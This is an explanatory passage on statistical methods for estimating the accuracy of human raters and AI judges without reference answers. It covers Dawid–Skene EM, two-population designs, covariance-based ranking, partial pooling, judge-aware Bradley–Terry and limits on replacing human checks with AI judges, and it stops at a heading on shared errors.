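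Doctors often record different answers for the same patient. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the patient's true condition. In their data, five anaesthetists graded 45 patients' health before surgery on a four-point scale. The anaesthetists worked from a standard form completed for each patient (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*). One anaesthetist graded all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the others graded them once, so each patient had seven grades.

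With four grades, a single accuracy figure leaves out a lot. An anaesthetist might confuse grades 1 and 2 but never 1 and 4. Dawid and Skene therefore gave each anaesthetist an error matrix, a table showing how often that person assigns each grade to patients of each true grade. The matrices depend on the true grades, and the best estimates of the true grades depend on the matrices. The algorithm alternates between them:

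1. Give each patient a provisional grade, for instance the one that most anaesthetists chose.
2. Compare every anaesthetist's grades with the provisional ones to fill in the error matrices, and count how common each grade is.
3. Treat those figures as correct and calculate the probability that each patient belongs to each grade. For a given grade, multiply its prevalence by the probability that each anaesthetist would assign the grades actually recorded. Then rescale the results for the four grades so that they add up to 1.
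4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the provisional grades, and repeat until the figures settle. A patient with a 0.9 probability of grade 1 and 0.1 of grade 2 now counts as nine tenths of a grade 1 patient and one tenth of a grade 2 patient.

This is a form of expectation–maximization, or EM, a general method for fitting models that contain unobserved quantities.

Step 3 can overturn a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, the prevalence of "yes" is 20 percent. Two raters answer "yes", and a third answers "no". The two who answer "yes" have sensitivities of 0.75 and 0.65 and wrongly say "yes" to 40 and 30 percent of true negatives. The third has a sensitivity of 0.9 and wrongly says "yes" to 20 percent. The two possible answers get these weights:

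- "yes": 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- "no": 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability of "yes" is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11 percent. The third rater seldom misses a true "yes", so a "no" from that rater is strong evidence against "yes", and "no" was four times as likely as "yes" to begin with.

The whole cycle is easier to follow with yes/no verdicts. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who independently read chest X-rays of 1,692 men employed in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Taking the majority verdict as the provisional answer, 76 men have thickening. Reader 1 missed 11 of them, a miss rate of 14.5 percent. One pass through step 3 gives these probabilities:

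| Readers who saw thickening | Men | Majority verdict | Probability of thickening after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 34 | Yes | Over 99.9% |
| 1 and 3 | 19 | Yes | 98% |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | Yes | 90% |
| 2 and 3 | 11 | Yes | 90% |
| 1 only | 23 | No | 10% |
| 3 only | 21 | No | 10% |
| 2 only | 59 | No | 2% |
| None | 1,513 | No | 0.03% |

Reader 2 raises more false alarms than the other two, so a man whom only reader 2 flagged is less likely to have thickening than one whom only reader 1 or reader 3 flagged. With these probabilities in place of the majority verdicts, reader 1's miss rate rises to 17.4 percent. Walter and Irwig's final estimates, which maximize the same likelihood, are higher still:

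| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, taking the majority as correct | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Miss rate, final estimate | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Standard error of the final estimate | 11.2 points | 17.1 points | 11.9 points |
| False alarm rate, final estimate | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Grading readers against the majority makes them look better than they are, partly because each reader's own vote helps to decide the majority. The final miss rates are still very uncertain despite the 1,692 X-rays, because they depend only on the men who have the condition, estimated at 5.4 percent, or about 91 men. Walter and Irwig add that reader 2 may have applied different criteria. The results would also fit correlated errors by readers 1 and 3.

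In the mirror-image solution for these data, prevalence is 94.6 percent and reader 1 detects 1.1 percent of the cases. Starting from the majority verdict normally keeps the algorithm from reaching this solution.

Dawid and Skene called their method slow but sure. Each round makes the observed verdicts at least as probable under the model as the round before, but the method can settle on a solution that is better than those close to it without being the best overall. A poor starting point makes this more likely.

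Small samples cause a different problem. With five anaesthetists and a four-by-four matrix for each, the model has to estimate 60 free error rates and three prevalences from only 315 grades. Pullin and colleagues point out that the algorithm often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1, including in the 1979 paper. A rate of 0 implies that an anaesthetist could never make a certain mistake, but the data show only that it didn't happen among a few patients. Pullin and colleagues' software avoids this by, in effect, adding eight imaginary ratings for each combination of rater and true grade, 60 percent of them correct. This also builds in a mild assumption that raters are usually right.

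*Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (Jung and Lease, 2012) tested the algorithm on systems from ten teams in a 2011 document-retrieval competition. The systems had labeled 16,758 examples as relevant or irrelevant. Jung and Lease estimated each system's accuracy, precision, recall and specificity from the systems' labels alone. For three of the four measures, the estimates correlated highly with scores based on 1,000 expert labels.

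A much simpler method usually did as well. It picks one system at random for each example, treats that system's label as correct, grades all ten systems against these labels, and averages the scores over 1,000 repetitions. The test is also a weak check on absolute accuracy, since estimates that were all ten points too high would still correlate perfectly with the true scores.

Some later versions of the model give all raters the same error matrix, and others pull each rater's matrix toward a group average. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) lets items differ in difficulty. Ibrahim and Fu note that it is unclear whether votes alone can identify such models.

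### Two tests in two populations

A hospital that wants to evaluate a new test often has only one established test to compare it with. Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough to estimate the accuracy of both if doctors apply them to two populations with different prevalences. The unknowns are two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. Each population supplies three free frequencies, so there are six equations for six unknowns.

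The count works only if each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. If those rates could differ, the second population would add five unknowns but only three frequencies.

Hui and Walter used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One population came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from a sanatorium in Missouri.

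| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

Mantoux was positive for 3.2 percent of people in the school district and 69.4 percent in the sanatorium, a rise of 66.2 points. The rise for Tine was 65.7 points. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, only the difference in prevalence can explain these rises, and the positive rate will rise more for the test that better separates sick people from healthy ones. The ratio of the two rises therefore measures the tests' relative performance. Each population also provides an equation based on how much more often both tests are positive for the same person than their separate rates would produce by chance. Together, these equations determine the absolute figures.

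Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7 percent of people in the school district and 71.7 percent in the sanatorium were infected. They estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4 percent of infected people and Tine missed 3.1 percent, with false positive rates of 0.7 percent for Mantoux and 1.6 percent for Tine.

Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture, Mantoux missed 3.0 percent and Tine 3.3 percent, within sampling error of the estimated miss rates. This is encouraging, but the 362 patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, and patients who all have the disease can't be used to measure a test's false positive rate. The data were also unusually easy to work with, since treating Mantoux as perfect and reading Tine's errors straight from the table gives nearly the same answer, with 3.4 percent missed and 1.7 percent false positives.

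Someone with two AI judges could try the same design on answers from a strong model and a weak one, since the share of correct answers would differ. But each judge would need to be equally good at spotting both models' mistakes, and the strong model's may be harder to spot.

### What the covariance matrix reveals

A hundred classifiers form 4,950 pairs, far more than the three-judge formula uses. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) uses all the pairs at once and allows sensitivity and specificity to differ.

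They start with the covariance of each pair of sources: the mean product of the two sources' verdicts, minus the product of their separate averages. Subtracting the averages removes the agreement that arises merely because both sources often say "yes". Let *e* be a source's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which equals *a* when its error rates are the same on both classes. If errors are conditionally independent, the covariance of sources 1 and 2 is

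4π(1 − π) × *e*₁ × *e*₂,

where π is again the prevalence. Every covariance has the same first factor, so in a table of all the pairs each entry is a constant times one number for its row and one for its column. Mathematicians call such a table a rank-one matrix. The entries on the diagonal, where a source meets itself, don't follow the pattern, and Parisi and colleagues replace them with values that do. The table's leading eigenvector then lists one number per source, proportional to *e*. Sorting these numbers ranks the sources by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

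An analyst can rank the judges without knowing the prevalence, but needs it to estimate their accuracies. For the three judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a prevalence of 50 percent makes 4π(1 − π) equal to 1 and the covariances 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. At 90 percent, the factor falls to 0.36 and the covariances to about 0.17, 0.12 and 0.09. An analyst who wrongly assumed 50 percent in this second case would still rank the judges correctly, but would estimate their accuracies as 0.74, 0.68 and 0.62.

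Parisi and colleagues also use the eigenvector to combine the verdicts. They multiply each source's verdict, +1 or −1, by that source's entry in the eigenvector, add the results and take the sign of the total. Accurate sources get more weight than they would in a majority vote.

In simulations, 100 independent classifiers with balanced accuracies from 30 to 80 percent labeled 600 items. The most accurate classifier had the largest entry in at least 80 percent of runs and ranked among the top five in over 99 percent. Even with reference answers for all 600 items, sampling error would sometimes have put the wrong classifier first.

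The 2013 paper also tested the method on 17 real datasets with known labels, using 33 standard machine-learning algorithms as sources. On some datasets the covariance matrix was nearly rank one, and the ways of combining verdicts did about equally well. On others the sources were barely better than guessing, or many of them made identical errors. On every dataset, starting the EM algorithm from the eigenvector-weighted vote gave a median balanced accuracy at least as high as starting it from the majority vote. This is good evidence for the combined labels, but it doesn't directly test the estimates of each source's accuracy.

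### What third-order statistics add

Jaffe and colleagues turned the ranking into estimates of each source's sensitivity and specificity. If the prevalence is already known, as when health authorities know how common a disease is, the covariances and the sources' averages are enough to calculate both. Otherwise, the prevalence has to be estimated from the votes, which can be done using sets of three sources.

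A third-order statistic is the average, over all items, of the product of three judges' verdicts after subtracting each judge's own average. It is zero when half the true answers are "yes", because positive and negative products cancel. When most true answers are "yes", the judges' averages are close to +1. A unanimous "yes" then gives a small positive product, while the rarer unanimous "no" gives a large negative one, so the statistic is negative.

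For the three judges at a prevalence of 90 percent, the average is −0.111. The covariances give each judge a number *v*, which is √(4π(1 − π)) times *e*. These are 0.48, 0.36 and 0.24, and their product is 0.0415. Dividing −0.111 by 0.0415 gives a ratio *r* of −2.67, and Jaffe and colleagues show that

2π − 1 = −*r* / √(4 + *r*²).

The right-hand side is 0.8, so the prevalence is 90 percent. If μ is a judge's average verdict, its two rates follow:

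sensitivity = ½ × [1 + μ + *v*√((1 − π)/π)]

specificity = ½ × [1 − μ + *v*√(π/(1 − π))].

Judge 1 says "yes" to 82 percent of items, so its μ is 0.64. Both formulas give 0.9, as expected. Three sources provide seven statistics (three averages, three covariances and one third-order statistic), which matches the seven unknowns that Walter and Irwig count.

Third-order statistics take more data to estimate reliably than covariances do. Jaffe and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that tries many values of the prevalence, calculates the sensitivities and specificities each implies, and keeps the value that makes the full set of votes most probable. It was more accurate than the third-order method in their simulations of ten classifiers with independent errors.

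Their 2014 paper reports a test on 19,000 telescope records, in which ten classifiers had to tell gamma rays from background signals. The researchers trained each classifier on 200 examples and repeated the experiment 30 times. Using the estimated sensitivities and specificities to combine the verdicts raised balanced accuracy by about two points over Parisi and colleagues' weighted vote, with an improvement in every run. Both methods clearly beat the majority vote. Like the 2013 test on real data, this one is mainly evidence for the combined verdicts.

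The problem is harder with more than two labels, but Jaffe and colleagues can still estimate how common each label is and how often each source recognizes it by comparing that label with all the others. They prove that averages and covariances from these yes/no comparisons generally can't determine which wrong label a source gives when it errs. Third-order statistics can provide that information. Ibrahim and Fu instead use the full table of how often each pair of raters gives each combination of labels. Their method works when, roughly, every label has a rater who hardly ever gives it to an item that belongs under another label.

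### Conditions for identification

The votes determine each source's error rates if all of the following hold:

- The data show which source gave each verdict.
- Every item has one right answer, and a source's error rates don't vary from item to item among items with the same right answer.
- Errors are conditionally independent. Covariances require this for every pair of sources, third-order statistics for every set of three, and the Dawid–Skene model for all the sources jointly.
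- There are at least three sources, or two sources applied to two populations that differ in prevalence but not in the sources' error rates.
- At least three sources are better or worse than guessing (both sources, in Hui and Walter's design), and the items include both true positives and true negatives.
- Outside knowledge rules out the mirror-image solution, for example because most sources are known to beat chance.
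- With more than two labels, the analyst has third-order statistics, or pairwise tables from raters who include a specialist for each label.

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to defend, as the shared mistakes of Kohli's nine AI judges suggest. Afshar, Chen and colleagues have since developed a label-free ranking method that allows for dependence between sources (*Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data*, 2024).

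Votes can sometimes show that errors are not independent. Four sources give 15 free frequencies for estimating nine unknowns, and Walter and Irwig suggest using the six left over to test how well the model fits. With three sources, no frequencies are left over, so the model can reproduce the votes exactly even when the errors are related.

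## Pooling accuracy across sources

The three-judge formula and the Dawid–Skene algorithm estimate each source's accuracy separately, so they need many verdicts from each source and a record of who gave each one. Many datasets omit the raters' identities or contain hundreds of raters who each labeled only a handful of items. In these cases, an analyst can still treat the sources as one class and estimate their average accuracy.

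### Verdicts without names

Suppose two members of a large class judge each yes/no item, and chance decides which two. Let *p* be the average accuracy of the class. If the members' errors are conditionally independent, both are right with probability *p*² and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)², so the share of items on which they agree is

*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2.

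If the pairs agree on 68 percent of items, the square root is 0.6 and the average accuracy is 80 percent. With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points.

Like the three-judge formula, this one needs items with one right answer and conditionally independent errors. It also makes three further assumptions:

- The choice of one judge is unrelated to the choice of the other and to the item. If skilled members tend to judge the same items as each other, pairs agree more often and the estimate is too high.
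- The class's average accuracy is the same on every item, whatever the true answer and however hard the item is.
- The average member beats guessing. Otherwise, 68 percent agreement could also mean an average accuracy of 20 percent.

When some items are harder than others, the formula overestimates accuracy. Suppose members are always right on easy items and right 60 percent of the time on hard ones. If half the items are hard, their average accuracy is 80 percent, but they agree on 76 percent of items, which the formula converts to 86 percent. *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (Uebersax, 1989) presents related methods for yes/no ratings that give either a direct estimate of accuracy or only an upper limit, depending on how the ratings come about.

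The agreement rate contains no information about how much the members differ in accuracy. Pairs agree on 68 percent of items whether every member is right 80 percent of the time or half are right 95 percent of the time and the other half 65 percent. Collecting ten verdicts per item instead of two wouldn't distinguish these cases, because an anonymous verdict has an 80 percent chance of being right in both.

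### What names add

To estimate the spread in accuracy, an analyst needs several verdicts from each source and an identifier that links them. In the mixed class, the stronger members agree with randomly chosen partners on 77 percent of items and the weaker members on 59 percent. With a few hundred linked verdicts per member, the analyst would see two distinct groups. In the uniform class, every member's agreement rate would approach 68 percent.

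Even very short records are informative if there are enough of them. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an example with many coins, each flipped twice. About a quarter land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times, and half land heads once and tails once. Since half of all flips are heads, the coins are fair on average. If they differed much from one another, more would have landed the same way twice, so nearly all the coins must be close to fair.

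For judges, a checked verdict is the equivalent of a coin flip. If someone checked two verdicts from every judge, both would be right for 64 percent of judges in the uniform class and about 66 percent in the mixed class. Detecting such a small difference would take thousands of judges.

Tian and colleagues prove that *t* checked verdicts per source are enough to estimate the class averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*ᵗ, where *p* is a source's accuracy, but nothing more about the distribution of accuracies. One verdict per source therefore gives only the mean, while two also give the spread. Maximum likelihood, a standard method, chooses the distribution of accuracies that makes the observed results most probable. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) show in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that this method is close to the best possible when sources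 far outnumber the verdicts from each.

### Complete, no and partial pooling

When a dataset has identifiers, the analyst must decide how much the raters' estimates should depend on one another. Three common models use the same formula for the probability of the labels that one item receives:

Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(*k*, *y*ⱼ).

Here πₖ is the prevalence of label *k*, *y*ⱼ is the label that rater *j* gave, and θⱼ(*k*, *y*) is the entry in rater *j*'s error matrix for answering *y* when the true label is *k*. The formula sums the products that the Dawid–Skene algorithm calculates for each possible true label. Pullin and colleagues explain that the models differ in what they assume about θ.

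- With complete pooling, θⱼ is the same for every rater. This is the homogeneous Dawid–Skene model, also called the multinomial model. It treats all the labels as the work of one rater, so it doesn't need identifiers, and the formula for unnamed pairs is a simple case of it.
- With no pooling, every rater has a separate θⱼ. This is the original Dawid–Skene model.
- With partial pooling, every rater has a separate θⱼ, but the model assumes that these come from a common distribution. This is the hierarchical Dawid–Skene model.

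The hierarchical model gives each rater a score γ for every combination of true label and answer, drawn from a bell curve for the class:

γⱼ(*k*, *y*) ~ Normal(*m*(*k*, *y*), *s*(*k*, *y*)²).

It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

θⱼ(*k*, *y*) = exp(γⱼ(*k*, *y*)) / Σ exp(γⱼ(*k*, *y*′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y*′. The values of *m* describe a typical member of the class and the values of *s* describe how much members differ. The model estimates both from the data. If the raters turn out to be nearly identical, *s* is close to zero and the result resembles complete pooling. If they differ widely, the result resembles no pooling.

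### A comparison on four datasets

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested these three models and three others. The first of the others, MACE, estimates how often each rater gives a genuine answer and which labels that rater favors the rest of the time. The second accounts only for differences between items, and the third accounts for differences between both items and raters.

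Three of the datasets came from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and had ten labels per item. The raters chose word senses (177 items, 34 raters), decided whether one sentence follows from another (800 items, 164 raters), or put events in order (462 items, 76 raters). The fourth came from Phrase Detectives, an online game about what the expressions in a text refer to. That dataset had 5,892 items, 294 players and four possible labels.

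Pooling can be useful when many raters give few labels. In the Phrase Detectives data, half the players gave 13 labels or fewer, while one gave 3,395. With four possible labels, a model without pooling has to estimate 12 free error rates for each player, so for many players it has about one label per error rate.

The table compares the three pooling models. The predictive score is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to labels withheld from it, averaged per item. Values closer to zero are better.

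| | Complete pooling | No pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, sentence pairs | 89% | 92% | 93% |
| Correct labels, Phrase Detectives | 87% | 94% | 89% |
| Correlation between estimated and measured rater accuracy, sentence pairs | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| The same correlation, Phrase Detectives | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Predictive score, word senses | −0.75 | −1.19 | −0.63 |
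| Predictive score, sentence pairs | −5.93 | −4.98 | −4.71 |
| Predictive score, order of events | −5.84 | −2.61 | −2.62 |
| Predictive score, Phrase Detectives | −4.67 | −2.99 | −3.02 |

Complete pooling did poorly on most measures. On the sentence pairs and Phrase Detectives, it recovered slightly fewer correct labels than a simple majority vote, which got 90 and 88 percent right. On the order of events, every model recovered 94 percent of the labels, but complete pooling was far worse at predicting withheld labels. It came closest to succeeding on word senses, where all the raters were more than 95 percent accurate and so differed little. The model without pooling had the worst predictive score there because it fitted noise in each rater's small sample.

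Of these three models, partial pooling was the best or nearly the best at predicting withheld labels on every dataset. But on Phrase Detectives it recovered far fewer correct labels than the model with no pooling. Paun and colleagues attribute this to the mix of players, in which a handful of skilled players gave most of the labels and many weaker ones gave the rest. The partial pooling model describes the players' abilities with a single bell curve, which fits two such groups badly. They suggest using a distribution with more than one peak.

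The Phrase Detectives data also include seven players who admitted to spamming. Their median accuracy was 55 percent, and the best reached about 74 percent, because they nearly always chose the most common label. A full error matrix shows that a spammer gives that label about equally often whatever the true answer is. The spammer's vote then adds the same weight to every possible answer, so it has no effect on the result. Complete pooling can't discount these votes because it assigns everyone the same matrix.

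Paun and colleagues still used some reference answers in the comparison, taking a small checked sample, such as five items per label, to choose between solutions that differ only in how they name the labels. As in Jung and Lease's test, the correlations don't show whether the estimates are accurate in absolute terms.

### Combining a class average with a few checks

Partial pooling is easiest to see when someone has checked a few of a judge's verdicts. Suppose the judges in a class have a mean accuracy of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and one of them is right on 5 of 10 checked items. The estimate of this judge's accuracy is 0.80 under complete pooling, which uses only the class mean, and 0.50 under no pooling, which uses only the judge's own checked items.

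A compromise treats the class as a number of imaginary checks. If the accuracies follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, that number is

*N* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1,

where *m* is the class mean and *s* its standard deviation. In this case *N* is 0.16/0.0064 − 1 = 24. The judge therefore starts with 24 imaginary checks, of which 80 percent, or 19.2, are right. Adding the real ones gives

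(19.2 + 5)/(24 + 10) = 0.71.

Statisticians use the term shrinkage for pulling each source's raw score toward the class average. Charles Stein showed in a related setting that shrinking a set of noisy estimates can lower their total squared error, even when the quantities being estimated are unrelated.

How far the estimate moves depends on the class's spread and the number of checks:

| Standard deviation of the class | Imaginary checks | Estimate after 5 of 10 right | Estimate after 50 of 100 right |
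|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.03 | 177 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.08 | 24 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 0.15 | 6 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| No pooling | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The same ten checks can thus give estimates from 0.61 to 0.78 for plausible values of the spread. An analyst who has only unnamed verdicts knows the mean but not the spread, so can't tell how much weight to give the ten checks.

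With a standard deviation of 0.08 across the class, ten checks lower the estimate of this judge's accuracy by nine points but leave it very uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.077. The estimate for a judge with no checks stays at 0.80 with the full standard deviation of 0.08, so an accuracy of 0.72 or 0.88 would not be surprising. A prediction interval for that judge has to account for this spread, even if the analyst knows the class mean precisely.

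Shrinkage also assumes that the sources are exchangeable, meaning nothing known in advance sets one apart from the others. An experienced Phrase Detectives player isn't exchangeable with a newcomer, and pulling both toward the same average would make the experienced player look worse and the newcomer look better than they are. An analyst who knows how long people have played can put experienced players and newcomers in separate classes.

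### Ranking models with unequal judges

AI judges often compare two answers instead of marking each one right or wrong. The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn these comparisons into a ranking. It gives each AI model being compared a score, and the one with the higher score is more likely to win. The usual form pools the judges completely by giving every judge the same chance of recognizing the better model.

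Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge a separate parameter, γ. The probability that judge *k* prefers model *i* to model *j* is

1/(1 + exp(−γₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))),

where *s* is a model's score. If two models' scores are one unit apart, a judge with γ = 1 prefers the better one 73 percent of the time. With γ = 3.5 the figure is 97 percent, and with γ near zero the judge is guessing. The method estimates the scores and the judges' parameters together from the comparisons, without reference answers.

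Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the fit to the comparisons, and neither does doubling every score while halving every γ. Xu and colleagues therefore fix the average score and the average logarithm of γ. They also require every γ to be positive, which rules out the solution where the ranking is reversed and every judge prefers the worse model.

In the simulations, ignoring the differences between judges produced biased scores, and more data only narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong values. The judge-aware model's 95 percent intervals contained the true scores close to 95 percent of the time, but the simulated data followed that model's assumptions.

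Xu and colleagues used ten AI judges to rank 20 models on real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on AI answers. The rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes was 0.9955 with judge-specific parameters and 0.9699 without them. The ranking with these parameters put GPT-4 first, as expected for the period, while the one without them put it third. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, with almost identical confidence intervals, so the data don't establish which was better.

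A second experiment mixed six weaker judges with two stronger ones. Rank correlation with a reference ranking rose from 0.83 to 0.92 when the model allowed for differences between judges. This is weaker evidence because the reference ranking came from applying the same judge-aware method to all the data.

The parameter γ measures how strongly a judge's preferences follow the ranking that the judges jointly support, not how accurate the judge is. If most judges favored long answers, the judge most sensitive to length could receive the highest γ. Xu and colleagues note this limit and also assume that the judges' errors are independent.

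Position bias is easier to isolate. *BayesJudge* (2026) uses each AI judge's verdicts on both orders of a pair. Swapping the answers leaves the difference in their quality unchanged but reverses the effect of position, so the model can estimate the two separately. The model also gives each human rater an error matrix like those in the Dawid–Skene model. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes several other versions of Bradley–Terry for unequal judges, including one with prior assumptions about the usual quality of raters.

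### Borrowing checks from other tasks and models

A company may use one judge to score answers on many rubrics, such as accuracy, tone and completeness, and have only a few human scores for each. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, describes a partial-pooling model for this situation. For each rubric, it predicts the human score from the judge's score with a straight line:

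human score = α + β × judge's score + error.

The intercept α corrects a judge that is too harsh or too lenient, and the slope β corrects one that exaggerates or understates differences. Five human scores are too few to estimate a line reliably, so the model treats the intercepts for different rubrics as draws from one bell curve and the slopes as draws from another. A new rubric therefore starts near the average line. Morandi also suggests watching the slope, because if it is probably below about 0.3, the judge's scores barely track human ones and no later correction can fix them.

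Morandi's experiment tests the straight-line correction but not the benefit of sharing information between rubrics, because it covers only one rubric. It uses GPT-4's scores in place of human ones and an artificial judge with a built-in curved bias. The judge's scores were off by an average of 0.71 points on a five-point scale. With 100 checked answers, the correction brought the average to within 0.08 points of the reference. Checking 1,500 answers helped little more, because a straight line can't remove a curved error. With that many, a more flexible neural-network method had an average error of 0.320 points per answer, compared with 0.359 for the straight line.

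Checks on one evaluated model can also carry over to another. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 AI models write feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judge one another's feedback. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid.

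Jain and colleagues jointly estimate the share of each model's feedback that is valid and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. They look for values that reproduce the share of each model's feedback that each judge passed, using the same equation that linked a judge's acceptance rate to the prevalence. The 196 pass rates outnumber the 42 unknowns but don't determine them, because raising the share of valid feedback by the same amount for every model can leave every pass rate unchanged if the judges' error rates shift to compensate. Human labels for one model's feedback remove this ambiguity by making it possible to measure each judge's sensitivity and specificity directly.

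The results fit this explanation. Without any human-labeled sets, the largest error in the estimated shares averaged 15.8 percentage points. With one labeled set, the method matched the best voting rule, which rejected feedback whenever at least four judges rejected it and had a largest error of 2.8 points. With five, the error fell to 1.2 points.

These figures make the improvement look larger than it is. With no labeled sets, the reported error is the largest of six models' errors, but with five labeled sets, only one model is left to test. The six models were also quite similar, with five between 92.8 and 95.4 percent valid and the sixth at 86.5 percent. Using the average of the other five models to predict each one would have been off by about 2.3 points on average. The judges therefore added information, but a good part of the accuracy came from the similarity between models.

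The method also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model, which may fail if a new model makes subtler mistakes. Labeling the feedback from five of the six models by hand took about 200 hours.

### How many checks a judge can save

To estimate how often a new model is right, a developer could have humans check a random sample of its answers. An AI judge can make that sample more informative. In the simplest method, the developer takes the judge's pass rate on many unchecked answers and corrects it by the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the checked ones. If the judge passes 62 percent of the unchecked answers, and passes 60 of 100 checked answers while humans pass 50, the corrected estimate is 52 percent.

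Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, work out how much such a correction can save. For pass/fail verdicts, even with unlimited judge verdicts, no unbiased method can make *n* human checks worth more than

*n*/(1 − ρ²)

checks without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The limit applies to methods that sample answers at random and use only the verdicts, not the content of the questions.

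For the earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, ρ² is 0.375 if half of a model's answers are correct. Combined with the judge's verdicts, 100 human checks can then be as informative as at most 160 human checks alone. If 90 percent of the answers are correct, ρ² is only 0.24, and 100 checks can be as informative as about 132. The judge's verdicts are less useful in the second case, even though they agree with the human verdicts more often.

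A judge can agree with human verdicts often and still not reduce the number of human checks needed. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time and a judge passes a random 90 percent of its answers. The judge's pass rate is correct on average and its verdicts match the human ones on 82 percent of answers, but ρ is zero. The developer would need as many human checks as before to know that the pass rate happens to be right.

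Dorner and colleagues' main result concerns new models that may be better than their judges. If a judge grades answers correctly at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers questions correctly, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the judge can at best double the value of the human checks. The limit depends on the judge's strength relative to the model's, so better judges don't remove it for models that are better still.

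In calculations for several models on MT-Bench and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the possible savings stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when strong judges evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges can save more if checking an answer is easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model raises the limit from two to four. Letting the judge state probabilities instead of pass or fail also increased the savings, but not beyond a factor of two for the strongest models.

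*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same relationship to calculate how many human ratings a study needs. If a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge, and the judge's ratings explain 70 percent of the variation in human ones (ρ² = 0.7), it needs only 65 with 2,000 judge ratings. More judge ratings can't reduce that number below 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.7). If the judge's ratings explain only 10 percent of the variation, the minimum is 180.

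Kim also recommends collecting more human ratings for the types of item where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. In one example, two types of item have 500 answers each, and ρ² is 0.8 for the first type and 0.3 for the second. The plan with the fewest human checks covers 33 answers of the first type and 61 of the second. Checking 150 and 45 gives the same precision but takes about twice as many checks. The savings over checking both types at the same rate are smaller, at most 12.9 percent in Kim's examples. All these plans require a value of ρ² from an earlier sample of human ratings.

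The choice of which answers to check can matter too. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other AI models to find a representative sample. Their method aims to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with human ones:

1. The judge and several other AI models score every answer.
2. A program calculates how well the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores across the whole set.
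3. It draws 20 random samples of the size that the human budget allows, and repeats the calculation within each one.
4. Humans score the answers in the sample whose result is closest to the result for the whole set.

The method works if a sample that represents the judge's agreement with other models also represents its agreement with people. Unell and colleagues tested it with five judges on 15 sets of human scores, using between 5 and 50 human-scored answers. Compared with random selection, it reduced the average error by 18.7 percent and the number of human scores needed for a given error by 32.5 percent. In a medical example, it needed 25 expert scores instead of 50, which saved $1,041.67 at five minutes per score and $500 an hour.

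The method's benefit is less dependable in a single use. Its average error was lower than random selection's in 84 percent of the comparisons, but in a single trial it came closer to the true correlation only 54 percent of the time. The advantage was largest for very small samples, and in single trials it had mostly disappeared once the sample reached 50 answers. A good correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate scores.

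## How shared errors distort the estimates

The three-judge formula, the Dawid–Skene algorithm and the formula for unnamed pairs all treat agreement beyond chance as a sign that judges are right. When judges make the same mistakes, these methods count that agreement as accuracy too. The resulting estimates are usually too high, and collecting more verdicts doesn't lower them.

### The size of the distortion

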